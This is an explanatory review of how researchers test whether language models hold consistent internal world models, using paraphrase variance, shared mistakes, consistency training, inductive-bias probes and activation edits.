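Real models pass only to a degree. Kunievsky and Evans measured that degree by splitting up the variance in a model's answers. They used 24 estimation tasks, each with 12 sets of values, such as different incomes, that counted as different intents. Each task also had 10 paraphrases. The variance divides into three shares:

$$IS + AS + MU = 1$$

Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share of variation between replies that is due to differences between intents. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share due to different phrasings of the same intent. Model uncertainty (MU) is the variation that remains between replies to the same prompt.

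Intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two smaller LLaMA models and about 50% for the larger models. Yet the smaller models had the higher ratio of IS to IS + AS, which made them look less dependent on phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans warn against reading this as better comprehension, because the smaller models' replies varied so much from run to run that neither intent nor phrasing made much difference. They therefore combine the ratio and IS into a single index, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high.

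They also suggest that a model has a coherent internal representation if its answers change appropriately when one value in a request changes. But a program that returns the largest number in the prompt would get a perfect score on the index without representing anything about the quantities it was asked to estimate. As long as the paraphrases keep the numbers, its answers depend only on the intent, so IS is 1 and AS and MU are 0.

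Kunievsky and Evans can reply that they didn't intend meeting their criterion to be enough to show that a model has a world model. In the 2026 version of their paper, they say that the criterion covers only the "first property of a world model", which is recognising the latent state. They note that robotics researchers also check whether a model's predictions are correct, and they present their criterion as a complement to accuracy. If consistency is only a necessary condition for having a world model, a lookup program that meets the criterion is not a counterexample.

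This is a fair defence of the 2026 paper, but the 2025 version said that a model meeting the two conditions has a world model. The lookup program is a counterexample to that claim if a world model has to include how states change. Calling consistency necessary also needs care, because the taxi model trained on random walks had a usable map and still failed on consistency.

### Repeated mistakes

Consistent answers are better evidence of a shared source when they are wrong. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's exact phrasing or language.

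To see why mistakes are informative, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under each of two phrasings, and every question has 20 equally tempting wrong answers. The model might use one stored answer for both phrasings, or it might have learned to answer each phrasing separately, with unrelated errors. These invented numbers give the following probabilities:

| Answers to the two phrasings | One shared source | Separate sources | Ratio |
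|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| Same mistake | 0.20 | 0.002 | 100 |

If a model makes the same mistake on two equivalent prompts, that is strong evidence that both answers come from a shared source, because separate errors would rarely coincide. Correct answers to both prompts are very weak evidence of this, since the model can learn the truth separately from many texts.

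The ratio is smaller when one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. If half of all errors are the same popular answer, such as Toronto for the capital of Canada, and the rest are spread evenly, the ratio falls to about 19. If all errors are that answer, it falls to 5. Unusual mistakes are therefore the best evidence, so a tester should check whether a shared mistake is also common in human writing.

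Models also repeat mistakes when the prompt stays the same. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) repeatedly ran AI agents, which take several steps to complete a task, on the same prompts. Agents that behaved consistently on hard tasks were scored wrong in 52 of 61 cases, and the paper classifies about 70% of those as real commitments to a wrong answer. But the hard tasks were those that models got right less than 40% of the time on average, so a high error rate was to be expected.

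Even the strongest evidence of a shared source doesn't show what the source is like. If the lookup table contains a wrong entry, the program repeats the mistake in every phrasing and language its rewriter can handle.

### One fact in several tasks

GPT-4o was much less consistent when Wolfram and Schein used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Its answers often conflicted, and Wolfram and Schein conclude that the answers may not reflect "a single universal world model".

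For example, suppose a model always says that New York is at 43° north, although it is at about 41°, and correctly puts Rome at about 42°. If it uses these positions to compare the cities, it should wrongly say that New York is further north. If it says instead that Rome is further north, its answers can't all be based on the same positions.

Paraphrases of a single question can't reveal this conflict. The lookup program would pass every paraphrase test on both questions, but its table has a separate entry for each question, and nothing makes the entries agree. Memorising answers that agree also gets harder as the number of questions grows. A model could memorise all 499,500 distances between pairs of 1,000 cities, but it could instead store the cities' positions in only 2,000 numbers. If those positions were slightly wrong, the mistaken distances would still fit together on a map. Finding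 this pattern in a model's errors would be good evidence that it stores something like a map.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tried something similar to the rewriter by prompting GPT-4 to use a canonical paraphrase of each question. At temperature 0, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 14.4% of the paraphrase tests and on 62.7% of the tests that linked several questions by Bayes' rule, a law relating probabilities. With a prompt designed for negated questions, it was inconsistent on only 2.9% of the negation tests but on 68.6% of the Bayes' rule tests. Errors in several answers can add up in a Bayes' rule test, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but prompting for one form of consistency clearly didn't produce the others. The paper adds that even if a system built from inconsistent models passes such tests, the inconsistency of those models may still be a concern.

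A model that gives conflicting answers may still represent something about the world. A forum post, *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, argues that language models contain many implicit models of the world but don't combine them coherently. People use several models too. A biologist thinking about a hormone, for example, uses rules of thumb about its effects and doesn't work through the chemistry. According to the post, a coherent world model includes understanding when to use each part, and language models switch between parts incoherently. A commenter on the post blames false answers on training that rewards a confident attempt over "I don't know". That could explain why a model makes things up, but it's less clear how it would explain conflicts between answers that the model gives reliably.

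### Changing a fact

A tester can also change a fact and see which answers change with it. Suppose a prompt says that France has moved its capital to Lyon. A model should answer "yes" when asked whether the French capital is on the Rhône, and it should say that the new French government offices are in Lyon. It should still say that the Seine flows through Paris. The tester can state the change in several ways and check that the answers stay the same.

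Changing a fact in the prompt, such as moving France's capital to Lyon, tests something that paraphrases don't, because the model has to change every answer that depends on that fact and keep the others the same. The lookup program can do this only if its table already has entries for that change, and it would need more entries for every other change someone might describe. In a domain with known rules, such as a street map, the tester can calculate the correct answers after the change and compare them with the model's.

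A model might handle a change stated in the prompt by relying on that statement, without altering anything it has stored about France. Changing the fact through further training is a harder test because the prompt no longer states the change. If the model fails this test, the training may not have reached every place where the network uses the fact, so the failure wouldn't prove that the original knowledge was incoherent.

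### Training for consistency

Developers can train models to answer consistently, and this affects how much a pass is worth as evidence. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, do it without using correct answers. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats, depending on the dataset. If more than half of the formats produce the same answer, training raises the probability of that answer in all of them. With $V$ formats, the first part of the loss is

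$$L = \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} -\log P(y^* \mid x_v)$$

where $y^*$ is the majority answer, $x_v$ is the question in format $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this part. A second part brings the distributions for the other formats closer to those that gave the majority answer most confidently. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question, so the questions on which the model is most divided contribute nothing.

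Across 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose on average by 11.6%, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9%. Accuracy can improve without correct answers to learn from because the majority answer is usually right. When it is wrong, training spreads the mistake to the other formats. If six formats produce "Lyon" and four produce "Paris", the loss pushes all ten towards "Lyon". A tester who later found "Lyon" under every format might take it as evidence that the model had stored a single answer during its original training, when the consistency training had produced the agreement.

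Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of responses and reinforces those that do better than the rest. They put different versions of the same request in one group, such as two requests for advice on choosing a college that differ only in ending with "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". They reward helpful responses with a stable amount of information, measured by entropy, and report that this made a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters vary less in its recommendations about jobs and investments.

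But two distributions can have the same entropy and different content. If a model recommended engineering or law to boys, and nursing or teaching to girls, with equal probabilities in each case, the entropies would be identical. The two prompts also aren't paraphrases, since they state different facts about the user. Fairness is a good reason to give both users the same advice, but doing so wouldn't show that the model understands careers.

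Consistency can also improve without the model learning any facts. Hejabi and colleagues describe earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who identified the parts of a network whose activity best predicted whether its answers to paraphrases would agree. Adding a vector to the hidden state at each part made the answers more accurate and less variable. The vectors were the same for every question, so they couldn't have supplied the answers.

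Training can even merge states that should stay separate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* shows this with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A small linear model trained to predict only the next stop learned to go from A to C. When it also had to predict the stop after that, the link from A to D became stronger, although no training route contained that move. This happened because C and D both lead to E, so learning about one affected the other.

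The same study trained transformers to find routes through random networks with 100 nodes. Predicting four tokens ahead instead of one raised the similarity of hidden states from 0.29 to 0.44 for routes with the same goal and the same next position. It rose more, from 0.11 to 0.30, for routes with the same goal but different next positions. The results were better on street networks, where similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for routes with the same next position and only from 0.09 to 0.12 for routes with different ones. A test that compared only equivalent histories would have shown improvement on both types of network.

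Suppose that, before consistency training, 40% of models with a usable representation would pass a strict test, as would 5% of models without one. Someone who started out 50% confident that a model has a usable representation should be 89% confident after it passes. If consistency training raises the pass rates to 90% and 80%, they should be only 53% confident after the same result. Passing because of training is still useful to people who need reliable answers, but it is weak evidence of how the model produces them.

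If training makes a model more consistent on forms outside the training, that restores some of the evidence for a world model. Models that Hejabi and colleagues trained on 5 or 10 formats also became more consistent on formats they hadn't seen. When the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, their answers became more consistent in 64 of 80 combinations. But the model that Kang and colleagues trained was slightly less consistent on new formats.

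These gains suggest that the models learned something general about ignoring format. They don't show that the models represent the subject of the questions, because a system that was only good at rewording questions would generalise in the same way. A more informative result would be if training on paraphrases of one question also made the model's answers agree across different tasks that use the same fact.

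### Learning something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a model learns easily rather than the answers it already gives. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise from a few examples in some ways and not others. Someone who understands gravity can learn about a new solar system from a handful of observations. Similarly, a model that represents the state of a domain should easily learn new functions of that state.

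In the simplest version of the test, the researchers assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random. They fine-tune the model on a small set of histories labelled with these numbers and ask it to label others. Then they start again with new random labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that history $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the model's label after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are based on these probabilities:

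$$P\bigl(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr), \qquad P\bigl(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\bigr)$$

These are consistency and sensitivity again, but for something the model has just learned. The labels were random, so the model can't have memorised the answers beforehand.

The scores below are some of the published results for an agent moving along a line of five positions and for Othello. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model is uninformative. "Untrained" networks had no earlier training on the domain.

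| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

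All the trained networks were good at predicting legal moves, but in Othello all five types tested became worse at telling different boards apart. The networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often predicted a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. Next-move training seems to have taught the networks enough about the board to choose a legal move, but not the full state. Networks that scored better on these tests were also better at learning facts about the board, such as which player had more discs.

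A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, predicted new orbits almost perfectly. It did poorly when it was fine-tuned to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance, but the formula that best described the transformer's predictions was different for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

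The version with random labels might not be very hard for the lookup program. If its rewriter works out the state correctly, one labelled history lets it label every other history that leads to the same state. So this version tests whether a model groups histories by state, not whether it represents how states change. The test with forces is harder because the force varies smoothly with a planet's position, and a lookup entry for one position wouldn't help with the positions around it.

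A network could also score poorly even if it represents the state, because fine-tuning may rely on other features that are easier to adjust. The networks were small and trained on a single domain, so we can't infer from the results how a large language model would learn about orbits.

### From close outputs to internal representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of models showing that even a tiny KL divergence between two models' output distributions doesn't guarantee similar internal representations. So finding a map inside one model doesn't establish that a second model contains a similar one, even if the two give nearly the same output distributions for every prompt.

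In the construction, each token has a vector of length $\rho$, and the hidden state for each input is closest in angle to the right token's vector. In a second model, the token vectors are shuffled among the tokens, and the hidden states are moved so that each keeps the same angle to the right token's vector. As $\rho$ grows, both models give the right token a probability approaching 1, and the divergence between their output distributions approaches 0. Increasing $\rho$ doesn't move the hidden states, so inputs that are neighbours in one model can still be far apart in the other. For example, one model might represent Paris next to Lyon and the other might represent it next to Tokyo, while both answer almost every question identically. In experiments, image classifiers that were about equally accurate also had clearly different representations.

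Another proposed distance between models is based on how the logarithms of probability ratios vary. A small distance does limit how different the models' representations can be. But the limit loosens as the hidden state gains dimensions, so it may guarantee little for a large language model.

This theorem is about two models that receive the same prompts. A simpler calculation shows a similar problem for paraphrase tests, which compare two prompts in one model. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" against every other reply are 10 under one phrasing and 20 under another. The probabilities of "Paris" are then 0.99995 and 0.999999998, so the total variation between the two output distributions is less than 0.00005. The final hidden states must still differ enough to change the log-odds by 10. Near-perfect agreement on an easy question therefore doesn't show that the network represents both phrasings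 in nearly the same way. Even identical final states wouldn't show that the network processed both phrasings the same way, because different computations can produce the same state.

### Changing the internal state

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Marcus criticises a study by Gurnee and Tegmark that extracted the locations of cities from a language model's activations. He argues that a correlation with location isn't a map, and that nobody with a real map would put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. Vafa and colleagues raise the related problem that several descriptions of the state may be recoverable from the same activations, and probing can't show which of them affects the outputs.

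Interventions address this problem. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes two studies of Othello as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models. In the first, from 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer to predict legal moves and then looked in its activations for a representation of the board. To test whether the predictions depend on such a representation, a researcher can edit the activations so that one disc counts as black instead of white. If the network uses the representation, its predicted moves should change to suit the altered board. In the taxi model trained on random walks, editing the represented intersection usually changed the predictions to match.

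Editing a network's internal state can provide evidence of cause and effect, which agreement between paraphrases cannot. But an edit can put the network into a state that would never occur naturally, and an edit that works in one situation may not work in others.

A single successful edit wouldn't rule out the lookup program either, because replacing "France" with "Italy" in the program's standard form changes its reply to "Rome". But the program stores only finished answers, so it can't compute a next state from an edited one. The taxi model usually could, moving on to the correct next intersection when a legal move followed an edit.

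The same approach could make paraphrase tests much more informative. A researcher could derive an edit from one phrasing of a question about France, then apply it to other phrasings and to different questions that depend on the same fact. If the model uses one representation for all of them, the answers should change together.
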